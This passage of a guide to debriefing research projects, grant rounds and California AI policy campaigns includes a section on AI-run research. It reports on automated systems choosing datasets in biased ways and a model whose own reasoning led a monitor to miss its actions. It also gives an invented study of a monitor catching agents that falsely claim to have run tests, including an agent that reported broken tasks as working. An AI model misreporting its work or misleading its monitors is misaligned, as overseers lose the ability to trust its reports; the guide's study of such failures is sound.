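The last trigger comes from a volunteer who wrote tutorials on reasoning tools. The project grew from a wiki page to eight posts and eight live events, and nobody stopped to reconsider it. The volunteer hasn't tested this trigger, but it would also have applied to Coordinal's app. A project longer than about two months should also have a debrief every four weeks, in case none of the triggers occurs.

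A research team can write a one-page plan before starting and use it in place of the Army's performance standard. The plan should state the question, the main steps with dates, the result the team expects and how confident it is, and what the team will do if it gets a different result. It also needs a stopping rule, such as "If we can't reproduce the published baseline by March 20, we stop and decide whether to continue." When the plan changes, someone should add a dated new version and keep the old one. Otherwise the team will compare its work with a plan it wrote halfway through.

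Everyone who did the work should attend, including contractors and whoever built the test environment, which in Anthropic's case was an outside company. One person from another project can facilitate and ask about things the team takes for granted. Anyone else who will rely on the result, such as a policy colleague, can say whether it answered their question. A researcher working alone needs at least one outsider in the debrief.

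### Using logs when AI agents did the work

When AI agents write the code and run the experiments, the team may not have seen what happened. The agents' logs then become the main record. They can include the agents' instructions, their written reasoning, the commands they ran and the output.

A finished paper is a poor substitute for the project's logs and code. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found that an automated auditor built on a language model did little better than chance at spotting certain flaws in AI-run research from the paper alone, and did far better with the logs and code. One of the two automated research systems it tested had to choose four test datasets from a list of 20. In 82 percent of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four, regardless of how the list was ordered. The other system normally chose the easiest datasets 18 percent of the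 time, but did so 47 percent of the time when its instructions included the best existing scores. Both systems are now old, but a reader of any one paper would still see only a plausible set of four datasets.

Nobody can read every log, so the team has to choose which ones to read. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends deciding what the analysis is for, then reading some logs by hand. It suggests sampling successes, failures, runs that barely passed, runs that hit a limit, and runs that succeeded suspiciously fast. To understand a particular moment in a run, reading about five steps on either side can be more useful than reading the whole log.

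An example from Dubois and colleagues shows why reading by hand comes first. A model had done unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking challenges. When the researchers read some of its failures, they found that it had declined key steps as too dangerous, so its score partly reflected unwillingness and not just lack of skill. They then searched all the logs for words like "sorry" and "dangerous", which turned up a few refusals but missed others that were worded differently. They therefore recommend using AI models to search at scale, with people checking the results.

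People preparing a debrief should read what the agent did before they read its reasons. Asking the agent why it did something may suggest where to look, but the July report on Claude went wrong by relying on what the models said they believed. In the September review, an automated monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when Anthropic removed the reasoning. The explanations had led the monitor to conclude that nothing was wrong.

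### An invented example: eight weeks that became fourteen

The following project is invented. Three researchers want to know whether a cheap AI monitor can catch a coding agent that claims to have tested its code when it hasn't. Their plan gives a 70 percent chance that the monitor will catch at least 80 percent of false claims. Its stopping rule is to halt and rethink if the pilot isn't finished by the end of week 4. The project takes six weeks longer than planned:

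| Stage | Planned weeks | Actual weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Build 40 coding tasks | 2 | 3 |
| Run a pilot | 1 | 1 |
| Run the main experiments | 3 | 3 |
| Add a second monitor for a collaborator | 0 | 1 |
| Repair broken tasks | 0 | 1 |
| Rerun the experiments | 0 | 3 |
| Write the paper | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **8** | **14** |

The team holds the debrief two days after submitting the paper. A researcher from another project facilitates, and the engineer has spent an hour preparing the table and pulling out six logs.

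| Minutes | Topic |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | The plan, the forecast and the stopping rule |
| 3–8 | Corrections to the timeline |
| 8–18 | Why the two longest delays happened |
| 18–26 | What to keep and what to change |
| 26–30 | Owners, dates and tests |

The lead begins by admitting that she agreed to the second monitor without looking at the schedule. The table shows that repairing the tasks and rerunning the experiments added four weeks and the second monitor added only one, although everyone is ready to accept her decision as the explanation for the delay.

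The facilitator asks the engineer how he found the fault. He says that in week 9 he opened a log to find an example for the paper and saw that the agent couldn't have run the tests, because the test command didn't work. The same was true of 11 of the 40 tasks. Another AI agent had built the tasks and reported that they all worked, and he had read its report but not its logs. The scoring script had then counted every missing test result as a false claim, even when the agent had been honest.

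The facilitator asks whether anything looked odd before then. The analyst says that several pilot runs ended in under a minute. She assumed that the agent was skipping its tests, which was the behavior the team hoped to study. Nobody else knew this. If she had opened one of those logs in week 4, the team would still have had to repair the tasks, but not to repeat three weeks of experiments. The stopping rule didn't help because it depended only on whether the pilot had finished.

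In the corrected experiments, the monitor caught 52 percent of false claims. The team agrees that this is a finding and not a fault. It keeps the written forecast, which made it easy to see that the result was a surprise, and chooses two changes:

| Change | Owner | Date | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people each read ten pilot logs, including the shortest runs, before any full experiment | The analyst | In use by May 8 | A colleague hides one broken task in the next pilot, and the readers find it |
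| The scoring script reports "no result" separately from "false claim" | The engineer | May 1 | The script labels all 11 broken tasks "no result" |

Someone also suggests that the team stop letting AI agents build tasks. The team records this as a hypothesis because it doesn't know how many faults its members would have made. On the next project, it will count the faults in tasks built by agents and in tasks built by team members.

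The debrief takes three person-hours, including preparation, but it comes too late to save this project any time. A 20-minute debrief after the pilot, in which someone asked "Has anyone read the logs?", could have saved three of the six extra weeks.

### What transfers poorly to research

A research team rarely repeats a whole project, so its most useful lessons will usually be about steps that recur, such as building tasks, running pilots, checking scores and answering reviewers. The team can test those lessons within a month or two, but it may take years to test lessons about which research questions to pursue.

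The Army's idea of success also fits research badly. A platoon that fails to take a hill has usually failed at its task, but a research team that finds no effect may have done excellent work, provided that its experiment could have detected an effect large enough to matter. The team should check this in the debrief, whatever the result. If null results always get a harder review than positive ones, researchers will learn to choose safe questions, and they will look less carefully for errors in results they like. In the invented project, the analyst overlooked the short runs because they resembled the finding she hoped for.

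Departing from the plan can also be good research. A team that notices something strange in week 3 and follows it up may learn more than one that finishes on time. In the debrief, the team can ask whether it decided to change course or drifted. A dated note such as "We are dropping the second experiment to investigate this" is enough to show that the change was deliberate.

Finally, some causes stay unknown. Anthropic had complete records and could rerun its models and search their training data, but it still found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. A team of three with half an hour will often fail to find one too. It can write "cause unknown" next to the problem, list the two most likely explanations, and decide what to record next time to tell them apart.

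## Debriefing a grant round

A funder may wait years to find out whether a grant did any good, whereas a research team often learns within weeks whether an experiment worked. By then, the people who approved the grant may have moved on or forgotten why they did. A funder that considers applications in batches, or rounds, therefore needs two debriefs. The process debrief takes place within days, while people still remember the round, and covers speed, workload, disagreements and the applicants' experience. The results debrief takes place a year or more later, when some results may be known, and covers what the grants achieved.

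### The process debrief

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs an annual round, mostly with money from the entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn. It recruits outside "recommenders" to judge how valuable various amounts of money would be to each applicant. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a recommender named Zach criticized that year's round before the fund had announced its decisions. SFF had told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer. One task was to glance at and score 150 to 200 applications in an hour, or about 20 seconds each. The forms were so long that Zach read none in full. Applicants had to wait five months for a decision.

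Ethan, who runs the organization behind SFF, replied with corrections. Zach had complained that the software regularly deleted changes. The edit log showed that one note had reverted to an earlier version and three had lost text. In a debrief with that log on the screen, participants could go straight to fixing the fault instead of arguing about how often it happened.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, had already reported having far too little time for well over 100 applications. By 2026 there were about 200. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi (2026) called Zach's specific criticisms valid, though he still viewed SFF positively overall after four rounds. The workload problem was predictable before the round opened, because 200 applications at ten minutes each take 33 hours, more than a recommender's whole time allowance.

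The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which specialized in small grants to individuals and new projects, struggled with delays. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), its departing chair reported a median response time of 29 days from January 2022 to April 2023, and a mean of 54 days over the fund's history. The periods differ, but a few very long waits probably account for much of the gap. A debrief should look at the longest waits as well as the typical one. *Uncommon career advice*, by a former applicant, argues that funders should set a hard due date and worry more about missing it than about total time.

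The chair had replaced three fixed rounds a year with rolling applications, and still thought this had brought in better grants. But it also left part-time managers, most of whom worked 3 to 10 hours a week, with dozens of separate deadlines. Applications rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023, and more and more decisions waited for the chair. The chair diagnosed these problems well, but published the diagnosis while stepping down and didn't expect to push for a major restructuring. A fund with rolling applications should schedule a process debrief every three months, since it has no end of round to prompt one.

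The coordinator can bring a page of figures to the debrief:

| Topic | Record to bring | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days each applicant waited, and days past the promised date | Who was waiting for whom? |
| Workload | Hours each evaluator spent, and hours promised | Which tasks never changed a decision? |
| Disagreements | The applications with the widest spread of scores | Did new evidence settle it, or a confident colleague? |
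| Applicants' experience | A short anonymous survey that includes rejected applicants | What did we ask for and never read? |

A debrief measures the round's performance against the date the funder promised. For example, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) asked for only 300 words at first and aimed to respond within two weeks, a target that is easy to check.

Some changes will still be guesses. Zach wanted a shorter application form, but Ethan expected that to attract more low-effort applications. SFF could settle this by shortening the form for one round and counting the low-effort applications. With one round a year, though, getting the answer would take a year, so an annual funder should also debrief after the first screening, when it can still change the rest of the round.

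### What funders have found when they looked back

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) reviewed 23 of the fund's grants about two years after it made them, using quick web searches and a little correspondence. Six had gone better than expected, five as expected, three less well than hoped, and three had failed. Sempere found very little information about the other six, which had received 36 percent of the money.

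Those six grants make the success rate uncertain. If all of them failed, 11 of the 23 grants met expectations (48 percent), and if all succeeded, 17 did (74 percent). Sempere was at first inclined to count silence as failure, but follow-up showed that some grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. A funder can ask its grantees directly, so it should be able to judge these cases better than an outsider searching online.

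Sempere also had to reconstruct what the fund had expected, and found some of the fund's reasoning opaque. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, avoided part of this problem by asking staff to include predictions in their grant write-ups, such as a 70 percent chance that a grantee would have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analyzes the results. Staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them as true or false.

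Over most of the range of probabilities, events happened about as often as staff predicted. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), was 0.217. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50 percent every time would score about 0.25. So staff knew roughly how uncertain to be, but were not very good at telling which grants would reach their milestones. Prieto notes that staff made most predictions in seconds or minutes.

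Prieto also found that staff were overconfident when they were more than 90 percent sure, but only eight scored predictions fell in that group. A larger concern is that investigators usually scored their own predictions. In addition, 487 of the 1,345 predictions that had come due were still unscored. Some predictions were also poor tests of a grant. For example, "We will want to renew this grant" can come true because the funder still likes the grantee, whatever the project achieved.

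GiveWell, which funds global health programs, compares grants with its original expectations, typically two to three years later, according to its *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks*. Its first grants to New Incentives, which pays caregivers in Nigeria small sums to have children vaccinated, were about twice as cost-effective as predicted, according to GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026). GiveWell's *May 2026 Updates* (2026) reports that a 2021 grant to Fortify Health, which fortifies flour, also did far better than expected. GiveWell then asked why it had underestimated the grant.

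These successes don't show how well GiveWell's grants do in general, because GiveWell conducts lookbacks only on selected grants. The reviews also need checking. Twelve days after publishing its first two lookbacks, GiveWell found an error in its impact estimates for New Incentives and rechecked both.

### Wrong about the person, wrong about the plan, or unlucky

To limit outcome bias, the reviewer should read the reasons and forecasts that evaluators wrote at the time before looking at what happened. If the grant disappointed, the group can then choose a label:

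| Label | What would support it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about the person | The grantee lacked a skill, or the time, that the write-up took for granted | How the funder checks past work and references |
| Wrong about the plan | The grantee did what they proposed, and it didn't have the expected effect | Which assumptions the funder tests before paying |
| Unlucky | Something the write-up had listed as a risk stopped a sound project | Nothing, unless it happens more often than forecast |

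A program can fail because its planners were wrong about both the people and the plan. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Let’s Stop Reinventing Potholes* draws lessons from CORAL, an after-school program funded by the Irvine Foundation. Its planners were wrong about the people because they expected grantees and staff to excel at work that was new to them. They were also wrong about the plan, since later research contradicted some of the program's assumptions, and even more money, time and experts would not have achieved the original goals. Irvine brought in an outside reviewer only after problems had appeared, which lost time and harmed its relationship with grantees. The article recommends committing at the start to a midpoint review, when doing so can't look like an accusation.

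Other cases are harder to label. In July 2022, the LTFF approved $100,000 for a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI that will let people switch it off, but little came of it. In the discussion of *Review of Past Grants*, the evaluator who handled the application said they probably wouldn't make the grant today, partly because of the missing output and partly because money was much more plentiful in 2022. A colleague believed that the grantee had put in the promised hours, which is evidence against the most damaging version of "wrong about the person".

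To tell whether the cause was a bad plan or bad luck, the funder would need to know how often such games work. The participants couldn't agree on the effect of even a famous one, which attracted 450,000 players in 11 days. One person knew of nobody it had led into AI safety work, while the evaluator knew several people who said they had discovered safety ideas through it. The funder could fairly label this result "cause unknown" and ask future education grantees to survey their audiences.

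"Unlucky" is the most comfortable label, so the group should check it against how often the evaluators' past forecasts came true. The group should also ask whether the funder caused the problem by paying late or giving half the money the project needed.

### The applicants who were turned down

A funder that reviews only the grants it made can't tell whether it chose well. If 60 percent of its grantees succeed, but 60 percent of the rejected applicants would also have succeeded, the evaluators did no better than choosing at random. None of the funders' reviews described here followed up on rejected applicants.

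Grantmakers often reject applications for reasons other than quality. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants, and says many good ideas missed out because the organizers couldn't evaluate them deeply enough, had conflicts of interest or ran out of money. Evaluators should record why they rejected each application, so that if a rejected project later succeeds, they can tell whether they may have misjudged it, for example by calling its plan unworkable, or just lacked the money to fund it.

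Some rejected projects go ahead anyway, and a reviewer can compare how they turned out with the written reasons for rejecting them. These projects will probably look better than the average rejected project, because another funder may have seen something good in them or the founder may have been unusually determined. Nobody can observe what the abandoned projects would have done with the money.

A lottery would give a fairer comparison. If ten applications seem equally good and the fund can afford five, it can fund five at random and later compare their results with those of the other five. Reliably detecting a difference between success rates of 60 and 40 percent would take nearly 100 projects in each group, or about 20 such rounds. The lottery would also mainly measure how funding affected borderline projects, not how well evaluators rank the rest.

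### An invented round: 60 applications and 15 grants

Suppose a small fund receives 60 applications, makes 15 grants totaling $900,000 and rejects the other 45. Three days after the last decision, four evaluators and a coordinator hold a one-hour process debrief. It takes nine person-hours in total, including three hours of preparation and one of writing up. Eleven applicants waited longer than the six weeks the fund had promised, nine of them for a second opinion from the same evaluator. The team decides that from the next round, any evaluator can give a second opinion, and the coordinator will check for stuck applications every Friday.

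Eighteen months later, the fund holds its results debrief. It sets aside two grants, the largest and the one that divided the evaluators most, and draws six at random from the other 13. The coordinator also spends ten minutes on each rejected application, checking whether the project went ahead. Twelve projects did, 20 didn't, and the coordinator couldn't tell for the other 13. The fund draws four of the 12 for a closer look.

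| Task | Person-hours |
|---|---|
| Check 45 rejected applications, 10 minutes each | 7.5 |
| Review six random grants, 3 hours each | 18 |
| Review two notable grants, 3 hours each | 6 |
| Review four rejected projects that went ahead, 2 hours each | 8 |
| Meet for 90 minutes, five people | 7.5 |
| Write up and assign changes | 3 |
| **Total** | **50** |

At $75 an hour, the two debriefs cost about $4,400, or half a percent of the money granted. For comparison, the Hewlett Foundation's spending on evaluation rose from 0.7 to 1.3 percent of its grants between 2013 and 2016, against a goal of 2 percent, according to its *Evaluation Quality and Spending Analysis* (2018).

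Four of the six randomly chosen grants met expectations. Six grants are too few to estimate the fund's success rate precisely, since anywhere from 5 to 11 of the 13 grants could plausibly have met expectations (a 95 percent range). The two notable grants don't belong in the calculation, because the fund picked them for being unusual. Even after four rounds with the same result, the range would be about 30 percentage points wide.

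The sample is much better at finding common faults. If three of the 13 grants share a problem, such as a budget that left out taxes, the six sampled grants have an 88 percent chance of including at least one of them. The sample is more likely than not to miss a problem that affects only one grant.

One of the four rejected projects has done very well. The true number among the 12 could be anywhere from one to eight, so the fund can't say how often it misses good projects. But it can learn from the written reason for the rejection, which was that no evaluator knew the applicant and nobody had time to investigate. Zvi described the same pressure in SFF's 2024 round. He was most confident when someone he trusted vouched for a project, and he worried that this favored insiders. The fund records the hypothesis that it misses good projects when no evaluator knows the applicant. In the next round,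 an evaluator will call each promising applicant whom nobody knows, and the coordinator will count how many calls change a decision.

The fund also needs to keep a record of what it learns. Zach complained that nobody at SFF was responsible for following an applicant from year to year. Oliver Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) introduces a new platform for grant rounds and says it will show evaluators past comments about returning applicants if the writers have shared them widely. Staff turnover makes record-keeping more urgent. The LTFF's managers decided in 2026 to close it, and *Closing the LTFF* (2026) attributes its track record mostly to particular people's judgment. A successor can learn more from the fund's written records if they include who predicted what, and why.

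### When the grantee may want another grant

Grantees know most about what went wrong, but they often report to the people who will decide on their next grant. LTFF grantees submitted progress reports every six months, and the fund used the reports when it considered later applications. This gives grantees a reason to describe a failed project as a learning experience and leave out periods when they made no progress. Zvi also points out that organizations that must keep justifying their existence have less reason to take big risks.

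An outside reviewer can help. According to Candid's *David and Lucile Packard Foundation Assessment of capacity building grants*, an external team reviewed each of the foundation's Organizational Effectiveness grants when it closed, comparing the results with the original objective. When every grant is reviewed, nobody has reason to feel singled out. But the team read the grantee's final report and then talked to the foundation's program officer, so a grantee would still have had reason to be careful. Interviews that the reviewer promises not to attribute would be safer, though in a round of 15 grants the funder may still recognize the story.

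Anonymous surveys have the same weakness in a small round. They work better for a large funder such as GiveWell, which surveyed its grantees in two batches in 2025 and planned to repeat the survey in 2026. They are also better for collecting complaints about the funder than details of a particular failure.

In the discussion of the video game, one commenter suggested emailing each grantee a form that shows their original proposal and asks how it went, with random audits to encourage honesty. This takes little work and would have filled many of the gaps in Sempere's review. An audit can catch a false claim about a published paper, but it can't show that a founder privately stopped believing in the plan.

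The funder can also reduce what grantees stand to lose. In the same discussion, the LTFF said it was much more comfortable reclaiming money that a grantee had used for the wrong purpose than money spent on a project that had made poor progress. Grantees often approached the fund themselves to change a project or return money, so some were evidently willing to admit trouble. A funder can write that distinction into the grant agreement, decide on any renewal before it asks for lessons, and begin the conversation by describing a mistake of its own. It shouldn't promise that failure will never count against anyone, because repeated failures are relevant to the next grant and grantees won't believe the promise.

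Evaluators also benefit from a favorable verdict. On Lightcone Commons, they earn 2 percent of the money that funders direct through them, and funders can increase the budgets of those whose earlier grants look good. This rewards good judgment only if someone else scores the results, so the evaluator who recommended a grant should supply the original reasons and let a colleague choose the label.

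Publishing every verdict would make candor even harder. Sempere kept most grant-by-grant assessments private because a harsh and possibly mistaken review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. A fund can publish the number of grants under each label and the changes it has made, but it should be more careful about publishing what impresses its evaluators. Zvi wrote in 2021 that SFF's process rewarded large requests and tidy stories with credible names attached. In 2024 he saw many applications of that kind and had to adjust his ratings.

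## Debriefing a policy campaign

A policy campaign is hard to debrief because it usually gets one result, a vote or a signature, that many organizations have tried to influence, whereas a grantmaker can compare dozens of decisions from a single round. Opponents change tactics between bills, so even a correct lesson can go out of date. Allies claim credit for a win because they have donors and members to answer to. The people who know the most are tired and may start work on the next bill the following day.

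State senator Scott Wiener sent California's governor, Gavin Newsom, AI safety bills in two consecutive years. This gives us a rare chance to check some of the lessons people drew from the first bill's defeat. That bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to follow written safety protocols, build in a way to shut their models down, and take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophes. It passed the Assembly 49–15 and the Senate 29–9, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which is based on accounts from anonymous supporters of the bill. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents.

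### Rival explanations of the veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He also wanted rules based on empirical evidence. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, Wiener replied that he would have welcomed this input while there was still time to amend the bill. In the same release, Teri Olle, whose organization co-sponsored the bill, blamed the influence of the tech industry's money.

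Other supporters also looked for motives beyond the stated reasons. Astral Codex Ten's sources pointed to donors and allies such as the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021. Zvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thought Newsom had done what he believed would help his presidential ambitions. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* accused the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz of leading a dishonest campaign, and Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, reported that the firm had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist.

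Critics of the bill blamed its contents. The Pelican Institute's *The Meteoric Rise and Spectacular Fall of CA's SB1047* quotes the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who thought the bill's mistake was to treat building powerful computer systems as inherently risky. Anthropic (2025) later criticized the bill's "prescriptive technical mandates". Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, supported some of its ideas but thought the perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language in the first draft had made it a target for criticism.

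These explanations tend to suit the people who offer them. The bill's sponsors have little to regret if money decided the outcome, and its opponents were right if the bill was badly designed. Either explanation could still be true, but a debrief needs evidence that doesn't depend on who is talking.

### What the second bill tested

SB 53 provides some of that evidence:

| Explanation of the veto | What happened with SB 53 | How far this tests it |
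|---|---|---|
| The bill selected models by size (Newsom) | Newsom signed a bill that also uses a computing threshold | Tested: a threshold wasn't enough to cause a veto |
| It imposed liability and technical mandates (Anthropic) | Wiener replaced them with disclosure | Partly tested: the result fits, but much else changed |
| The governor's office gave its input too late (Office of Senator Scott Wiener) | Newsom's own experts reported before Wiener finished the bill | Partly tested, for the same reason |
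| The first draft made enemies (Kohler and Klaus) | Wiener began with the least disputed parts | Partly tested, for the same reason |
| Donors and lobbyists decided it (Astral Codex Ten) | Companies lobbied more quietly, against a weaker bill | Untested |
| Misleading claims turned people against it (Transformer) | Opponents used different arguments | Untested |

The threshold is the clearest case. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same figure as in SB 1047, and puts the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). Newsom could fairly reply that a crude threshold matters less when the duties are light. But a campaign that had taken his veto message literally and rewritten the bill around high-risk uses would have spent months replacing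 a threshold he was willing to sign into law.

After the veto, the policy analyst Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047, suggested splitting the bill into smaller pieces, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protections. Astral Codex Ten doubted that this would win anyone over, since opponents had ignored earlier concessions. The second bill, SB 53, tested that prediction because it was close to what Ball had proposed. Several industry groups still opposed it or demanded amendments, so the doubt was partly justified, but the campaign needed the governor's support rather than theirs. The bill also gained Anthropic's endorsement and a favorable statement from the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, who had written against SB 1047 and then served on Newsom's expert group.

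A debrief after a win should ask which concessions were necessary, because the governor's signature doesn't show this. It is the kind of question a team that has just won is least likely to ask. The committee lists 13 ways in which the bill had been narrowed to address opponents' concerns since an earlier committee vote. These include dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. If Newsom would have signed the bill with audits in it, the sponsors didn't need to give them up.

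Other predictions made after the veto were wrong. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, had expected broad consumer protection bills to dominate AI policy in 2025, but those bills made little progress. Some supporters of SB 1047 had warned the industry that the next bill would be much harsher, but it was much milder. A campaign that planned its 2025 around either prediction would have prepared for the wrong kind of bill.

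### Opponents who adapt and allies who claim credit

Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes how the opposition changed. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz and others loudly argued that liability would stifle small companies and, misleadingly, that developers could go to jail if someone misused their products. In 2025 the industry made its case mostly in private and complained about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a similar European code or a federal safety agreement. Opponents of regulation also set up two super PACs, funds that can spend unlimited amounts on elections.

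A durable lesson from 2024 would be to keep a list of opponents' arguments, update it after every hearing, and give one person the job of answering new ones. The more obvious lesson, to rebut the jail claim sooner, would have been good advice for 2024 but nearly useless a year later.

Opponents' statements about their plans aren't much of a guide either. After the veto, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz seemed to be stepping back from the debate over AI regulation (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*). By August 2025 the firm was backing one of the super PACs. When SB 53 became law, another member of the firm's staff warned that the law could squeeze out start-ups, according to Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025).

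Allies' statements about a win need the same caution. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) calls the signing the conclusion of a multi-year campaign led by Wiener, the organization and two other groups. Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) credits recommendations the governor had requested. Both could be right. The campaign for SB 1047 made the issue hard to ignore, and Newsom announced his expert group when he vetoed the bill. According to Lawfare, too, the earlier failure shaped SB 53's success. If so, a debrief held in October 2024 would have recorded the SB 1047 campaign only as a defeat, even though it later helped SB 53 pass.

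### Methods from the evaluation of advocacy

Professional evaluators have worked on these problems for about twenty years, mostly for foundations that wanted to know whether their advocacy grants were doing any good. Three of their methods suit a campaign debrief.

**An intense-period debrief** is a group discussion or a set of interviews held shortly after a burst of activity, such as the weeks around a major vote. Harvard Family Research Project's *Evaluations to Watch* (2007) traces the method to spring 2006, when the nonprofit Innovation Network was evaluating a coalition for US immigration reform. A compromise in the Senate coincided with huge street protests. The evaluators read hundreds of emails and sat in on calls, but interviewing the leaders during this period was unthinkable. Afterwards everyone was burned out, and nobody had recorded what happened in meetings with policymakers.

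The evaluators therefore wrote a short set of questions for use just after such periods. Coffman and Reed's *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation* gives examples, including what triggered the period, who decided how to respond, how partners heard about the decision, and what worked. The method can establish what people did and knew, including in private, but not that their work changed the result, because none of them can directly observe the policymaker's reasoning.

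**A timeline rebuilt from several accounts** lists events by date, using documents where they exist and at least two people's memories where they don't. It can rule out a cause that came after its supposed effect, and it shows where people's accounts disagree. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), a podcast interview, Wiener recalls publishing an outline of SB 1047 in 2023 and texting it to investors and technology executives, including some he expected to dislike it. He says hardly anyone replied. He also sent a draft to people who later opposed the bill, and some of them called it reasonable. The bill drew very little discussion for three months after he introduced it, and then popular accounts on X attacked it.

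If that account is right, secrecy doesn't explain the opposition well, and a debrief in spring 2024 would have done better to ask who could stop the bill and whether they had read it. Wiener seems to have taken silence to mean that the bill would get ordinary treatment, when busy people just hadn't looked at it yet.

The same interview shows why documents should come first. Wiener says he thinks the veto message described the bill as having "created its own weather system", but that phrase isn't in the message. He also remembers nearly 80 percent support in polling that included a poll both sides ran jointly, while Astral Codex Ten reports that a joint poll found 62 percent support to 25 percent opposed. He may have had another poll in mind. Neither slip matters much, but Wiener knew the bill better than anyone and was speaking only a year later.

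**Process tracing** is a way to test explanations of a single case. The team lists the steps an explanation requires, works out what evidence each step would have left, and looks for it. Some evidence must exist if the explanation is true, but finding it proves little. If donors changed Newsom's mind, they must have reached him before he decided, but proof that they did wouldn't show that they persuaded him. Other evidence would be nearly decisive but may never turn up, such as a memo showing that his staff planned for him to sign the bill until a particular phone call. The team should test rival explanations the same way, because evidence that fits all of them equally well doesn't help the team choose between them.

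*Things I Learned Making the SB 1047 Documentary* informally traces the opposition's talking points from letter to letter. It concludes that they began with Andreessen Horowitz, passed to Fei-Fei Li and then to members of Congress, and ended up in a statement by former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. Astral Codex Ten adds that the congressional letter and Pelosi's statement both cited an article in which Li claimed the bill's "kill switch" would wreck open-source AI. This is decent evidence that the argument spread that way. But it doesn't connect the argument to the governor's decision, since his message mentions neither open-source models nor a kill switch. The argument may have influenced him without his saying so, or it may not have mattered to him.

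Process tracing works much better with records made during the campaign. Coffman and Reed describe an easy way to create some. Three or more advocates rate each policymaker's support and influence from 1 to 4, and their own confidence in those ratings from 1 to 3. For SB 1047, a rating of the governor marked "very influential, support unknown, confidence 1" would have shown the sponsors that they most needed to find out his position. Accurate ratings of the legislature wouldn't have saved the bill, which passed easily there before the governor vetoed it.

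### A documentary that took 27 weeks

Some parts of a campaign are much easier to learn from than its outcome, because the team controls them and can measure their time and cost. The filmmaker Michaël Trazzi planned to make a documentary about SB 1047 in 6 weeks for $55,000. It took 27 weeks and cost $157,000, about $14,000 more than he had raised.

He spent about $5,800 per week instead of the $9,200 he had planned. That fits his own diagnosis that he tried to work quickly without enough staff and kept having to raise money before he could hire. In November he had a rough cut ready for a conference, but he made it with an editor and software he later dropped, so he could reuse little of it. Finding a new editor took most of December. In January, money was still short and wildfires in Los Angeles disrupted the editor's work. Seven people then worked full time and finished the film by the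 end of March. He spent April waiting for outlets such as the New York Times and Wired, which liked the film but couldn't fit it into their publication policies, and released it on YouTube in May. It got 20,000 views, or one for every $8 spent.

At week 6 the film should have been finished, and Trazzi had at most a rough cut. A half-hour debrief at that point could have asked:

- Which steps have to wait for another step, and how long will each take?
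- How much of the conference version will we use in the final film?
- Who has to join before the work can speed up, and what will they cost?
- Who will show the film, and have we asked what they accept?
- If it takes six months, who will it be for?

The question about distribution would probably have helped most. Trazzi could have asked several outlets about their policies in a few emails while he was looking for an editor. The last question matters because Newsom had already vetoed the bill, so a film released the following May had to interest people who had never heard of SB 1047. Trazzi now thinks the film should have spent more time explaining AI safety to them.

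The debrief should also have produced a new schedule. Trazzi estimates that having a team ready from the start would have saved two months, and working in person another month. Subtracting both still leaves about 14 weeks, more than double the six planned. The plan was therefore unrealistic, and wildfires and slow hiring explain only part of the overrun.

### A procedure for campaigns

**Before the first hearing, the team should write one page** that names the people who can stop the bill, gives a probability for each stage, and separates the provisions the team won't give up from those it would trade. The probabilities make the result easier to interpret. The day before the veto, prediction markets put SB 1047's chance of being signed at 33 percent, according to Astral Codex Ten. Shortly before the legislature finished with SB 53, Ball told Transformer he was about 75 percent confident that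 Newsom would sign it by the end of September. The likelier outcome happened both times, so neither result alone gave anyone who shared those forecasts a reason to rethink everything.

**Hold a hot wash within two days of each vote or hearing.** Fifteen minutes is enough for five questions:

- What happened that we didn't expect?
- What did someone ask that we couldn't answer?
- Which arguments were new?
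- What did we concede, who wanted it, and what did they do in return?
- Whom do we need to call before the next stage?

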